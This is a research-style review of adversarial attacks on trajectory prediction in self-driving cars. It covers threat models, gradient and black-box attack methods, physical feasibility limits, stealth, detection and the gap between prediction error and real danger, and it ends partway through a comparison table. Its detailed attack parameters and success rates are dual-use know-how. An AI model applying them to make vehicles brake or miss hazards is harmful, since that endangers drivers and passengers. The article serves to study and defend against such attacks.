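# Adversarial attacks on trajectory prediction in autonomous driving: threat models and attack objectives

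## How a self-driving car uses predictions of other vehicles

Trajectory prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds, based on their recent motion and, often, a map. A self-driving car needs these forecasts because it plans its path several seconds ahead, and another road user may move into that path before the car gets there. An adversarial attack on trajectory prediction deliberately corrupts the forecast. In the basic version, the attacker drives a nearby vehicle (the adversarial vehicle) in a way that makes the self-driving car under attack (the ego vehicle) mispredict where that vehicle will go next. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe their attack in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* as the first such attack to take real-world driving constraints into account.

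A wrong forecast can do damage only through the software that chooses the car's path and speed, and that software may not react to it.

### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually divide a self-driving system into stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, also includes object tracking and localisation, which works out where the ego vehicle is.

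Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) in the left of two lanes going the same way, with a slower car ahead in the right lane. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the scene. Detection software finds the slower car in each frame and typically outputs only a box around it and a label. Tracking software links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object. Prediction software uses the object's past positions to forecast its future ones. The planner combines that forecast with the map, the traffic rules and the ego vehicle's own state to produce a path with a speed at every point. Control software turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

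The prediction stage receives the slower car as a short list of coordinates, sometimes with a heading or a map attached. Whoever drives that car determines the coordinates by driving, so an attack is possible without touching the ego vehicle's software. The planner does not necessarily check the raw detections again. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform, the prediction module packages each detected obstacle with its predicted trajectory, and the planner reads that package instead of the perception output. Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* likewise describes the planner's working data as obstacles with their predicted trajectories, plus the current status of the ego vehicle.

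### What a prediction contains

A trajectory is a sequence of states at a fixed time interval. Each state holds a position and sometimes a speed, an acceleration and a heading, as Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) set out in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*. The observed history is the stretch of past states that the model receives. The prediction horizon is how far ahead it forecasts. Both are short. Zhang and colleagues used three public collections of recorded traffic, with these settings:

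| Dataset | Setting | Positions per second | Observed history | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | Urban | 2 | 6 positions (3 s) | 6 positions (3 s) |
| NGSIM | Highway | 5 | 15 positions (3 s) | 25 positions (5 s) |
| nuScenes | Urban | 2 | 4 positions (2 s) | 12 positions (6 s) |

With nuScenes, the model forecasts a car's next six seconds from four positions half a second apart. At every time step, it drops the oldest position, adds the newest, and forecasts again, so successive forecasts for the same car overlap.

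Four points are rarely enough to tell what a driver is about to do, so many models output several candidate paths, each with a probability. For the slower car, a model might assign 70% to staying in its lane, 25% to moving left, and 5% to braking hard. Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue that on a highway, where everyone moves steadily, a planner mainly needs one accurate path, while at a busy crossing it needs every plausible manoeuvre, including the unlikely ones. To get a single prediction from a multi-outcome model, Zhang and colleagues took the most probable path.

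### How benchmarks score a prediction

Write $s_k$ for the position that the other vehicle actually reaches $k$ steps from now, $p_k$ for the predicted position, and $T$ for the number of steps in the horizon. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \lVert p_k - s_k \rVert_2$$

The final displacement error (FDE) counts only the last step:

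$$\mathrm{FDE} = \lVert p_T - s_T \rVert_2$$

Neither contains a direction. A forecast that puts the slower car three metres too far to the left scores exactly as badly as one that puts it three metres too far back. Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure attacks that fake a particular manoeuvre, such as a lane change to the left, so they added signed deviations:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} (p_k - s_k)^{\top} r_k$$

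The unit vector $r_k$ points in the direction of interest. For longitudinal deviation, it points along the actual motion, which Zhang and colleagues approximate by the step from $s_k$ to $s_{k+1}$. For lateral deviation, it is perpendicular to that motion. Reversing $r_k$ reverses the sign, which gives four measures (left, right, front and rear).

Predictions with the same ADE can have different lateral deviations. Suppose a car is driving straight ahead and the prediction covers 12 steps. If the predicted path drifts left by another 0.3 metres at each step, ADE is 1.95 metres, FDE is 3.6 metres and lateral deviation is 1.95 metres to the left. Urban lanes in these datasets are about 3.7 metres wide, so the prediction ends with the car in the next lane. If the prediction falls behind the real car by another 0.3 metres at each step, ADE and FDE are the same, but lateral deviation is zero and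 the prediction only underestimates the car's speed. If the predicted position is 1.95 metres to the left and right of the real one on alternate steps, ADE is still 1.95 metres, but both signed deviations are zero because the left and right errors cancel.

For models that predict several possible paths, the usual metrics are minADE and minFDE, which score only the best path. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022) says these metrics exist so that researchers can compare such models with those that predict a single path. A model could score well by offering hundreds of guesses, so benchmarks cap the number of candidates, as *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) notes. *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) follows the rules of Argoverse, another collection of recorded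 traffic, which allow six paths. Both scores come from the path whose endpoint is closest to the true one, and the scene counts as a miss if none of the six ends within 2 metres of it.

minADE is lenient because it scores only the candidate closest to the true future. If the slower car does move left, the 25% candidate earns an excellent minADE, although the planner may have given more weight to the 70% candidate. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) instead averages the error over 20 sampled predictions, because on the road nobody can know in advance which sample will be closest to the true future.

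Da and colleagues attribute the popularity of ADE and FDE to their simplicity. Traffic recordings already contain the paths vehicles took, so scoring a new model requires no simulator, planner or test track, and the results, in metres, are easy to compare. However, the scores describe average accuracy over the recorded scenes, and Hagenus and colleagues point out that such recordings contain very little about rare events. The scores also assume that the recorded path is the one correct answer. This no longer holds once simulated vehicles react to one another, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) treats ADE in that setting as a measure of resemblance to human driving, not of accuracy. ADE is questionable even for its original purpose of choosing between models. Across 9,059 real-world scenarios, Da and colleagues found only a weak relation between a predictor's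 ADE and how well the car drove with it, and *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) likewise concludes that ADE on recorded data is not a reliable guide to driving performance.

### From a predicted path to a driving decision

A planner's use of forecasts is easiest to see in an older, fully documented design. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes the planner that Baidu had put into dozens of test vehicles from September 2017. The system plans at least eight seconds or 200 metres ahead in less than 100 milliseconds on average, so it can make several new plans every second.

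The planner's central operation is to step through the predicted path of each moving obstacle and compare it with where the ego vehicle would be at the same moment. If the two bounding boxes overlap, the planner marks a blocked region on a graph of distance along the ego vehicle's path against time. It then chooses a speed by drawing a line through the graph that avoids the blocked regions. If the line passes below a region, the ego vehicle yields and arrives later, and if it passes above, the ego vehicle overtakes.

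Suppose the forecast shows the slower car cutting into the left lane in two seconds, 40 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's current position, and continuing at 5 metres per second. If the ego vehicle holds 10 metres per second, it will reach the slower car about four seconds after the cut-in, 60 metres from its current position. That falls within the eight-second plan, so the planner has to find a slower speed profile or another lane. If the slower car was not going to change lanes, the ego vehicle has started braking unnecessarily.

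Slowing down competes with the alternatives on cost. The planner searches a coarse grid of candidate paths and adds up penalties for jerky motion, for straying from the centre of the lane and for closeness to obstacles. The obstacle penalty depends on the distance $d$ between the bounding boxes:

$$C_{\mathrm{obs}}(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & d > d_n \\ C_{\mathrm{nudge}}(d - d_c) & d_c \le d \le d_n \\ C_{\mathrm{collision}} & d < d_c \end{cases}$$

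An obstacle farther away than $d_n$ adds no penalty to a path. Between $d_n$ and the safety buffer $d_c$, the penalty grows as the gap narrows, and the planner may move the car sideways within its lane, which Fan and colleagues call a nudge. Inside the buffer, the penalty is large enough to rule the path out. A similar search selects the speed, and a second optimisation smooths both the path and the speed. The planner does this for each available lane in parallel, then decides whether to change lanes by comparing the best results using a cost function and safety rules. For fast-moving obstacles, it prefers changing lanes to nudging.

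A self-driving car continues as planned unless it predicts that another vehicle will get in its way. A forecast can therefore be off by several metres without changing the plan, provided that neither the predicted path nor the real one comes near the car's own.

Path and speed also depend on each other, as Fan and colleagues show with an example of an oncoming car. Both vehicles travel at 10 metres per second and would meet 40 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. The planner first shifts the path sideways to make room at that point and lowers the passing speed to 5 metres per second. Slowing down moves the meeting point to 30 metres, so the planner moves the sideways shift there and lets the vehicle accelerate again by the 40-metre mark. A different prediction of the oncoming car's path would have changed both the ego vehicle's position and its speed.

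Because the car replans constantly, a single bad forecast may be replaced a fraction of a second later. A persistent error can matter more, even when it involves a distant object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack that injects a fake object into the lidar data. Even when the fake object is at medium range, the prediction module can extend its motion into a conflict right in front of the ego vehicle, causing the planner to brake hard. According to their analysis, the attacker has to sustain the fake object reliably from frame to frame.

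### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small alteration, chosen to make a model's output as wrong as possible. In a standard example from image recognition, researchers made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. In what *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the white-box case, an attacker has full access to the model and can use its gradients to search for the alteration. The common method is projected gradient descent (PGD). For trajectory prediction, PGD starts with a small random perturbation $\delta$ of the observed history $H$, runs the model, and computes the gradient of the attack objective $J$, which measures how much $J$ would change if each coordinate in the history shifted slightly. It then takes a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises $J$, and projects the result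 back into the set $S$ of permitted perturbations, for instance those that move no position by more than a fixed distance. In symbols, $\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \eta\,\nabla_{\delta} J(H+\delta)\big)$. (The "descent" in the name comes from treating $-J$ as a loss to minimise.) Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 100 rounds of this. $J$ can be ADE, lateral deviation, or anything else with a usable gradient, whether or not raising it would create danger on the road.

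### Separate modules, joint models and end-to-end driving

The Apollo planner is one of several separate modules connected by clearly defined interfaces. Kapse writes that such designs make faults easier to trace but let errors in one module spread to the next. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add that a prediction module developed on its own may produce predictions that the planner cannot use effectively.

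One response is to integrate prediction with planning. A strictly sequential system predicts how the other cars will move and then plans the ego vehicle's trajectory around them, ignoring how the ego vehicle's actions could change their behaviour. Integrated methods can model the influence in both directions. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) distinguishes five ways of combining the two tasks but reports that most existing systems still use the sequential one. For those systems, the overlap check above is still a fair description of how a forecast is used.

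End-to-end systems go further by training one model, or a tightly coupled set of models, for the final driving behaviour. In the narrow sense, the term means a system that takes in sensor data and outputs steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building such systems. Guan and colleagues find the label badly overloaded, because many research systems called end-to-end keep recognisable internal structure. UniAD, an influential model from 2023, still has components for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its designers organised them all to improve the plan.

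Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, takes an approach between modular and end-to-end designs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialised modules to a few large models, and rejects pure end-to-end driving as too opaque. Although more specific than most, this is a company's account of its own product, and Axios observes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single decoder that predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle. A separate onboard layer then verifies those trajectories.

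These differences affect which objectives an attacker can use. Modular systems and joint models that still output predicted paths have explicit forecasts, so ADE and lateral deviation are well defined for both. A pure sensor-to-steering model may have no such output. Its behaviour can still depend on how nearby cars move, but an attack on it would need an objective based on what the ego vehicle does. A verification layer like Waymo's makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on the layer's inputs. If the layer relies on the same false forecast as the plan, it could approve the plan.

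## What an attacker driving a nearby vehicle can know and do

The attacker in this research has a car and a computer, and can influence the ego vehicle only by driving. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the attacker chooses a time window within the next few seconds, computes a path that will cause the ego vehicle's prediction model to make errors, and drives that path. How realistic the attack is depends on the attacker's goal, how much they know about the model, how precisely they can drive, how well they can anticipate surrounding traffic, and how normal their driving has to look.

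Poisoning a model's training data requires access to the developer's data but no car. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as a separate line of research. An attacker who alters the map, one of the inputs that Li and colleagues list in their survey, must also do so by some means other than driving.

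### Goals

An attacker driving nearby can make the ego vehicle predict a collision that would not happen, which is called a false-positive collision. In the usual example, the ego vehicle brakes or swerves to avoid a cut-in that never comes. On a highway, the main danger comes from the traffic behind. An attacker in front can also make the ego vehicle predict a slowdown that doesn't happen. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the adversarial vehicle stays on its route about 10 metres ahead, but its speed fluctuates slightly. At one point its predicted path shrinks by half, and the planner slows the ego vehicle down.

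The attacker can also hide a manoeuvre. In another case from Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, the adversarial vehicle is moving into the ego vehicle's lane. Without the attack, the forecasts show the lane change almost at once. With it, they show the vehicle continuing straight ahead, and the ego vehicle finds out about the lane change 2.5 seconds later. At 10 metres per second, the ego vehicle covers 25 metres in that time. A false-negative collision occurs when the two vehicles are on course to collide but the ego vehicle predicts no collision. The researchers consider this far more dangerous than a false alarm, because there may be no time left to avoid the crash. It also puts the attacker, who is in the other vehicle, at greater risk than a false alarm does.

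An attacker might want to harm a particular person, damage a rival company's reputation for safety, or cause traffic jams, as Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*. Their attack misleads the ego vehicle's lidar with objects placed around a parked car, but the same motives apply to an attacker driving a nearby vehicle. Making the ego vehicle brake needlessly would be enough to achieve the last two aims.

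The attacker may also want to corrupt the forecast for a third vehicle. This is possible because many models account for interactions between road users, so one car's history affects the forecasts for its neighbours. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the attacker's driving makes the model predict that another car, which is about to turn right, will turn left.

Cao and colleagues measured the effect with two models on nuScenes. Trajectron++ summarises each vehicle's history and combines the summaries in a graph. AgentFormer lets one vehicle's state at one moment directly affect another vehicle's state at a later moment. Under attack, the average displacement error for all vehicles except the attacker's was 2.03 metres with AgentFormer and 1.98 metres with Trajectron++. Without an attack, the map-using versions of these models had errors of 1.83 and 1.88 metres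 respectively. If the averages are comparable, the attack increased the average error for the other vehicles by only 10 to 20 centimetres. This average could hide a large error for one close neighbour, which is all an attacker would need. Still, Cao and colleagues conclude that the forecast for the attacker's own vehicle is easier to corrupt.

### Knowledge of the model

Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters and the past and future paths of every vehicle in the scene. They justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The principle is a good reason to test a model this way, but it does not make the attacker realistic. Lou and colleagues, who also assume full knowledge, suggest that an attacker could trick the manufacturer's engineers into revealing the models, reverse-engineer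 an identical car, or choose a victim that runs open-source software. Choosing such a victim is the easiest option, but it works only if the victim's operator has not retrained the models.

A weaker, black-box attacker can run the model and read its forecasts but has no access to its parameters or gradients. Zhang and colleagues simulated this attacker with particle swarm optimisation, which starts with a set of candidate perturbations (ten in their tests) and scores each by running the model on it. It then moves every candidate towards the best one found so far and repeats, for up to 100 rounds. On Apolloscape, this attack produced about the same prediction errors as the white-box attack across three models. The white-box attack needed smaller perturbations overall, because it used the gradient to avoid changes that made no difference.

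Gradients matter less here than in image recognition because the search space is small. An Apolloscape history has six positions with two coordinates each, so the attacker chooses only 12 numbers, all within tight limits. Cao and colleagues call black-box optimisation slow and unreliable, but they compare only attacks that use gradients, so their experiments do not contradict Zhang and colleagues' result.

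*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with even less information, who submits a history and learns only whether the forecast is now wrong by more than a chosen amount. The search starts from a random path that causes an error this large. It then moves that path as close as possible to the original, keeping only steps that still cause such an error. The attacker has 1,000 queries per scene, although one of the worked examples used 2,007.

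Li, Yan and colleagues describe these conditions as typical of real-world attacks, which seems too strong. To produce the yes or no, a program has to compare the numerical forecast with the path the vehicle takes next. A passing self-driving car reveals neither the forecast nor the yes-or-no answer. An onlooker can see only whether the car brakes or swerves, which also depends on the planner, and cannot replay the same traffic scene 1,000 times. In practice, the attacker would have to run the search in advance on a copy of the system. Anyone with a copy can probably read the forecasts too, and so would not need to rely on yes-or-no answers.

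The attacker's remaining option is to compute the path against a substitute model they have access to and hope that it also misleads the one in the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models trained on Apolloscape, and 90.25% of the transferred trajectories raised the prediction error, though that figure counts any increase, however small. When the new model was FQA, which relies mainly on the last two positions, its error was 61% to 65% of the error on the model that the attack was designed for. The share was 40% to 43% for GRIP++ and only about 16% for Trajectron++. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Trajectron++ is harder to mislead because it uses more features of the trajectory.

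Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure that counts only the increase in error. At least 77% of that increase carried over between versions of the same model with and without a map. Attacks also transferred between AgentFormer and Trajectron++. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacks in earlier work as remarkably transferable between models trained on similar datasets.

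Both transfer experiments are limited because the substitute and target models were trained on the same public recordings. A model trained on a company's own fleet data, with a different history length and sampling rate, is harder to attack, and these results do not show how much harder. Secrecy still offers little protection for published research models.

### Which paths a car can drive

An attacker who could change the car's trajectory without limits could easily mislead a prediction model, for example by making the car jump ten metres sideways between observations. Researchers therefore restrict the perturbation, and their choice of restrictions strongly affects the results.

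The simplest restriction is on position. Zhang and colleagues let each position in the history move by at most 1 metre, because a car about 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre urban lane has 1 metre of room on each side. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues use the same reasoning with a 3.5-metre lane and get 0.9 metres.

A position limit alone still permits impossible driving. Suppose the attacker shifts successive positions 1 metre left, 1 metre right and 1 metre left again. With positions recorded every half second, the sideways acceleration at the middle one is

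$$\frac{1 - 2(-1) + 1}{0.5^2} = 16\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

which is more than one and a half times the acceleration of gravity. With ten positions per second, it would be 400 m/s².

So Zhang and colleagues added limits on speed, on acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and on how quickly each acceleration changes. They took these limits from the recordings themselves: for each quantity, they computed the mean and standard deviation over the dataset and allowed values within three standard deviations of the mean. The main limits came out as follows:

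| Dataset | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration along the path (m/s²) | Acceleration across the path (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 21.1 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| NGSIM | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| nuScenes | 17.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

If a perturbation $\Delta$ of the history $H$ breaks any limit, the attack scales the whole perturbation by $\theta$, the largest number between 0 and 1 for which $H + \theta\Delta$ satisfies every limit. The check includes three recorded positions before and after the altered stretch so that the altered path joins the real one smoothly.

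Cao and colleagues object that dataset statistics are too coarse to describe what a vehicle can do. Their example is that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², while a top sports car manages about 10. Such values arise because recordings contain only positions, and computing acceleration from positions means taking differences twice, which magnifies small measurement errors. The example doesn't apply to the nuScenes limit used by Zhang and colleagues, which was 2.55 m/s² and not the maximum in the data. It applies better to their Apolloscape limit of 9.9 m/s², which is almost exactly what the sports car can reach.

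Cao and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence. When they ran Zhang and colleagues' attack on nuScenes, between 9% and 19% of the resulting paths, depending on the model and the test, had bends too tight for a real car. They then replaced the attack's limits with those of real vehicles and restricted the curvature directly, which removed almost all of the attack's effect. AgentFormer's average displacement error was 1.83 metres without an attack, 2.34 metres under the original limits and 1.88 metres under the corrected ones.

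The problem is worse at higher sampling rates. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues ran the same attack on left turns recorded in a driving simulator at ten positions per second. The average acceleration exceeded 30 m/s², and the average curvature corresponded to a turning radius of less than 5 centimetres.

### The bicycle model

Cao and colleagues' alternative is to perturb the driver's inputs and let a model of the car work out the positions. They use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. The car has a position $(x, y)$, a heading $\theta$ (here an angle, not the scaling factor above) and a speed $v$. The driver controls the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$, which is one divided by the turning radius and depends on the steering angle. If $\tau$ is the length of a time step and a prime marks a value one step later, the changes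 are:

$$\begin{aligned} v' - v &= a\tau, & \theta' - \theta &= \kappa v\tau, \\ x' - x &= v\tau\cos\theta, & y' - y &= v\tau\sin\theta. \end{aligned}$$

Suppose the adversarial vehicle is travelling straight at 5 metres per second. The driver steers slightly left for half a second, with a turning radius of 50 metres, then right by the same amount for another half second. The heading changes by 0.05 radians and then returns to its original direction, leaving the car about 12 centimetres to the left of its original line. The motion model cannot produce a sideways jump, because the car has to turn before it can move across the lane.

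The attack has two stages. A nuScenes history has only two positions per second, too few to recover what the driver was doing. In the first stage, Cao and colleagues fill in the gaps with straight lines, calculate the accelerations and curvatures that this path implies, and adjust them until the simulated car passes through the recorded positions without exceeding the limits of a real vehicle. In the second stage, the attack changes those accelerations and curvatures slightly, runs the bicycle model to get new positions, and feeds them to the prediction model. Every step is differentiable, so the program can compute how each change in acceleration or curvature affects the forecast error and apply projected gradient descent. Penalty terms discourage paths that come close to other vehicles or stray more than about 1 metre from the original.

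This attack raised AgentFormer's error to 3.39 metres with no curvature violations, compared with 2.34 metres for the earlier attack. The earlier method had therefore missed effective, drivable paths under realistic limits. One likely reason is that it shrinks the whole perturbation when any part of it breaks a limit. But much of the new attack's effect came from moving the forecast's starting position. When Cao and colleagues left the car's recorded state at the start of the forecast unchanged, the error was 2.23 metres.

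The bicycle model also permits some motions that a real car cannot make, because it is kinematic and ignores forces. Sideways acceleration is $v^2\kappa$, so a curvature of 0.05 per metre gives 1.25 m/s² at 5 metres per second but 20 m/s² at 20 metres per second, far more than ordinary tyres can provide. A fixed limit on curvature is therefore realistic only at low speeds, and a highway attack also needs a limit on sideways acceleration.

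Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues also restrict what the attacker does after the forecast. They perturb the car's future path along with its history, and keep the future path close to the original manoeuvre. Otherwise, an attacker who means to turn left and wants the ego vehicle to predict something else might alter the approach so much that the car can no longer make the turn, which would make the ego vehicle's forecast correct. In their left-turn scenes, Trajectron++ had an average displacement error of 0.12 metres without an attack. Zhang and colleagues' attack raised it to 3.07 metres. Perturbing the controls raised it to 1.03 metres, or to 0.25 metres when the future manoeuvre was also protected.

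Feasible attacks can be stronger than this, and their effect varies greatly between models and traffic scenes. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues applied the same method to recordings from German roundabouts, where the adversarial vehicle tries to enter in front of the ego vehicle. The attack moved no position by more than 0.25 metres, but it raised Trajectron++'s error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. In the same test, the error of another model, ADAPT, rose only from 0.54 to 0.66 metres.

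Li, Yan and colleagues, by contrast, impose no physical limits during the search. They expect a path close to a real one to be drivable, and they use a model of vehicle dynamics only afterwards, to decide which attacks count as successful. This check is essential because a path close to a real one can still be undrivable, as the zigzag above shows.

### Driving the computed path

Lou and colleagues object that an adversarial path is hard to drive precisely. The bicycle model answers part of this objection by ruling out paths the car cannot follow, but the attacker must still reach each position at the right moment. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attack raised the average displacement error by 86% without moving any position by more than 0.2 metres. A human driver could hardly reproduce such small differences on demand. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could let software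 drive, which is plausible but requires the adversarial vehicle to be a precisely controlled automated car.

The prediction model receives positions that the ego vehicle estimates from its own measurements, and these estimates add further error. The attacker also does not know when the ego vehicle samples the positions. At two samples per second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres between samples.

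The best evidence on how much imprecision an attack can tolerate is indirect. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise to the observed positions, makes 20 forecasts and averages them. In the roundabout scenes, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres cut Trajectron++'s error under the weakest attack from 4.99 to 1.41 metres. In the left-turn scenes, it made almost no difference. So only some attacks seem to depend on exact positions. The added noise is a rough stand-in for a driver's imprecision, because averaging cancels errors that a single forecast would keep, and because a real driver drifts smoothly off a path rather than jittering at every step.

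Misleading several forecasts in a row is harder than misleading one. For a single forecast, the attacker has to control only the history behind it, but six in a row on Apolloscape require control of 11 positions, most of which belong to several overlapping histories. A position that helps to corrupt one forecast may spoil the attack on the next. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of attacks with an average deviation of more than half a lane width fell from 53.6% for a single forecast to 22% for three seconds of consecutive forecasts. The 22% figure is more relevant because the ego vehicle replans constantly.

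### Computing the attack before the traffic moves

Tests on recorded traffic let the attack program use information that a real attacker would not have. The prediction model's input includes the recent paths of all nearby vehicles, and part of those paths is still in the future when a real attacker has to start driving. The attacker therefore has to forecast how the other vehicles will move in order to plan the attack.

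Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to know the future paths of other road users, using GRIP++ on 75 Apolloscape scenes. Their attacker knew the first three seconds of each scene, used GRIP++ to predict where everyone else would go in the next three, and computed the attack from those predictions. This attack achieved 95% of the effect of one computed from the real paths, because the adversarial vehicle's own history largely determines its forecast. In a separate test, removing half or all of the other vehicles did not clearly change the prediction error under attack.

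This is reassuring for the attacker only if the aim is to make the forecast wrong. To make the ego vehicle brake, the false path has to cross the ego vehicle's path at the right time, so the attacker also needs to know where the ego vehicle will be. Lou and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for assuming that the victim drives at a particular speed. An attacker who wants to corrupt the forecast for a third vehicle must predict even more, because that vehicle's movements directly affect the attack. The 95% figure also comes from recordings, in which nobody reacts to the attacker. On the road, the ego vehicle might slow down after the first odd forecast, making the rest of the attacker's plan out of date.

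### Looking like an ordinary driver

An attacker could probably make any self-driving car brake by weaving wildly, without any computation. An adversarial path is interesting only if it looks like normal driving, because the ego vehicle might otherwise treat the attacker's car as a hazard and because the attacker may want to avoid blame.

The 1-metre limit also makes the attack harder to notice, since it keeps the car in its lane. A smaller limit makes the attack stealthier but weaker. *SA-Attack* (2024) also requires the path to be smooth, without sharp turns or jerks. It first searches without constraints for path shapes that the prediction model is sensitive to, then uses a model with continuous curvature to generate drivable versions.

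Cao and colleagues showed five licensed drivers 50 of their adversarial paths, drawn on a map. On average, the drivers judged 2.2 of the 50 to break traffic rules. Obeying traffic rules is a weak test of stealth, because speeding up and slowing down for no reason is legal but can still look strange. A drawing also shows these speed changes less clearly than a view from the next lane.

Software can detect irregularities in a path that are hard to see when the path is drawn. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their adversarial paths changed acceleration unusually often, so they built a detector that flags any path on which the acceleration varies too much. It caught 88% of the attacks but also flagged 27% of normal paths. Attacks are presumably so rare that nearly every alarm would be false, so the ego vehicle could not treat each one as an attack. It could respond mildly, for example by smoothing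 the flagged paths before making a forecast. In Zhang and colleagues' test, this reduced the error under attack by 12% and raised the error in normal traffic by 6%. Smoothing also changes little when the adversarial path is already smooth. The hidden lane change attack worked even though the prediction model had been trained on smoothed and deliberately perturbed paths.

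## Why a large prediction error need not cause harm

Most published attacks search for the path that maximises ADE, FDE or one of the signed deviations. In 2026, Li and colleagues still used ADE and FDE as attack objectives, along with making one manoeuvre look like another. A high score on any of these error metrics shows that the forecast was wrong, but it follows from the metrics' definitions, without any experiment, that a high score does not show that anyone was in danger.

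### From error to harm

A wrong forecast of another vehicle's motion causes harm only if three things follow. First, the error must make the ego vehicle's plan seem to conflict with the other vehicle's path when it doesn't, or seem clear when it isn't. Second, the planner must then brake or swerve for no reason, or carry on when it should brake. Third, that response must lead to something dangerous, such as a rear-end collision.

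Write $e_k$ for the position where the ego vehicle plans to be $k$ steps from now, and $B(x)$ for the area that a car covers when its centre is at $x$. The planner sees a conflict if

$$B(p_k) \cap B(e_k) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for some } k.$$

A real conflict exists if the same condition holds with the actual position $s_k$ in place of the predicted position $p_k$. Only the predicted path conflicts with the plan in a false-positive collision, and only the actual path does in a false-negative collision.

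ADE and FDE depend only on $p_k$ and $s_k$, not on the ego vehicle's position, $e_k$. If the ego vehicle were a kilometre further back and the forecast stayed the same, ADE would not change, but every conflict would disappear. Conversely, if the two cars are due to pass 10 centimetres apart, an error of 11 centimetres can be enough for the forecast to show a collision.

A small enough prediction error rules out a false alarm, because shifting a car by some distance cannot make it overlap with an object farther away than that. Suppose the other vehicle's actual path always stays at least 1.9 metres clear of the ego vehicle's plan. If the predicted heading is about right, a forecast can show a collision only if at least one predicted position is off by 1.9 metres or more. With six forecast points, one such error contributes at least about 0.32 metres to ADE. An ADE below 0.3 metres therefore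 excludes a false alarm in this situation, but with an ADE of 3 metres the forecast may or may not show a collision.

Lateral deviation adds the direction of the error but still doesn't account for where the ego vehicle is, whether it will reach the same place at the same time, or what its planner will do. Li and colleagues' other goal, making a car that is driving straight appear to be turning, has the same limitation because the false turn matters only if the ego vehicle is near it.

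Cao et al. and Lou et al. both make this objection to distance-based attacks, but it is older than most of those attacks. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) describes a driver about to turn right next to a self-driving car, and two forecasts equally far from the driver's actual path. One forecast makes the self-driving car take evasive action, while the other does not change its plan.

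They also measured this in a small simulation, where a vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting others. They learned a planning cost from 64 runs and computed how sensitive it was to small changes in the predicted positions. In a head-on encounter, two forecasts had identical errors (ADE 0.075, FDE 0.15), but the sensitivity was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the vehicle's path and 0.21 for the one that veered away. The correct forecast had a sensitivity of 0.57, so a high value means that the other vehicle matters to the plan, not necessarily that there is danger.

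### Five forecasts compared

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving in the middle of its lane, with another car in the lane to its left. The centres of the lanes are 3.7 metres apart, and each car is 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long. When the cars are level, the gap between them is 1.9 metres. Distances along the road are measured between the cars' centres, so two cars in the same lane touch when they are 4.5 metres apart. The forecast has six points, half a second apart.

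In cases A to D, the other car continues straight, but the forecast wrongly shows it drifting sideways. In case E, the forecast shows the car continuing straight, but it moves sideways.

| Case | Other car at the start | Sideways error at the six points (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Lateral deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anywhere in its lane | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 m away from the ego lane | None |
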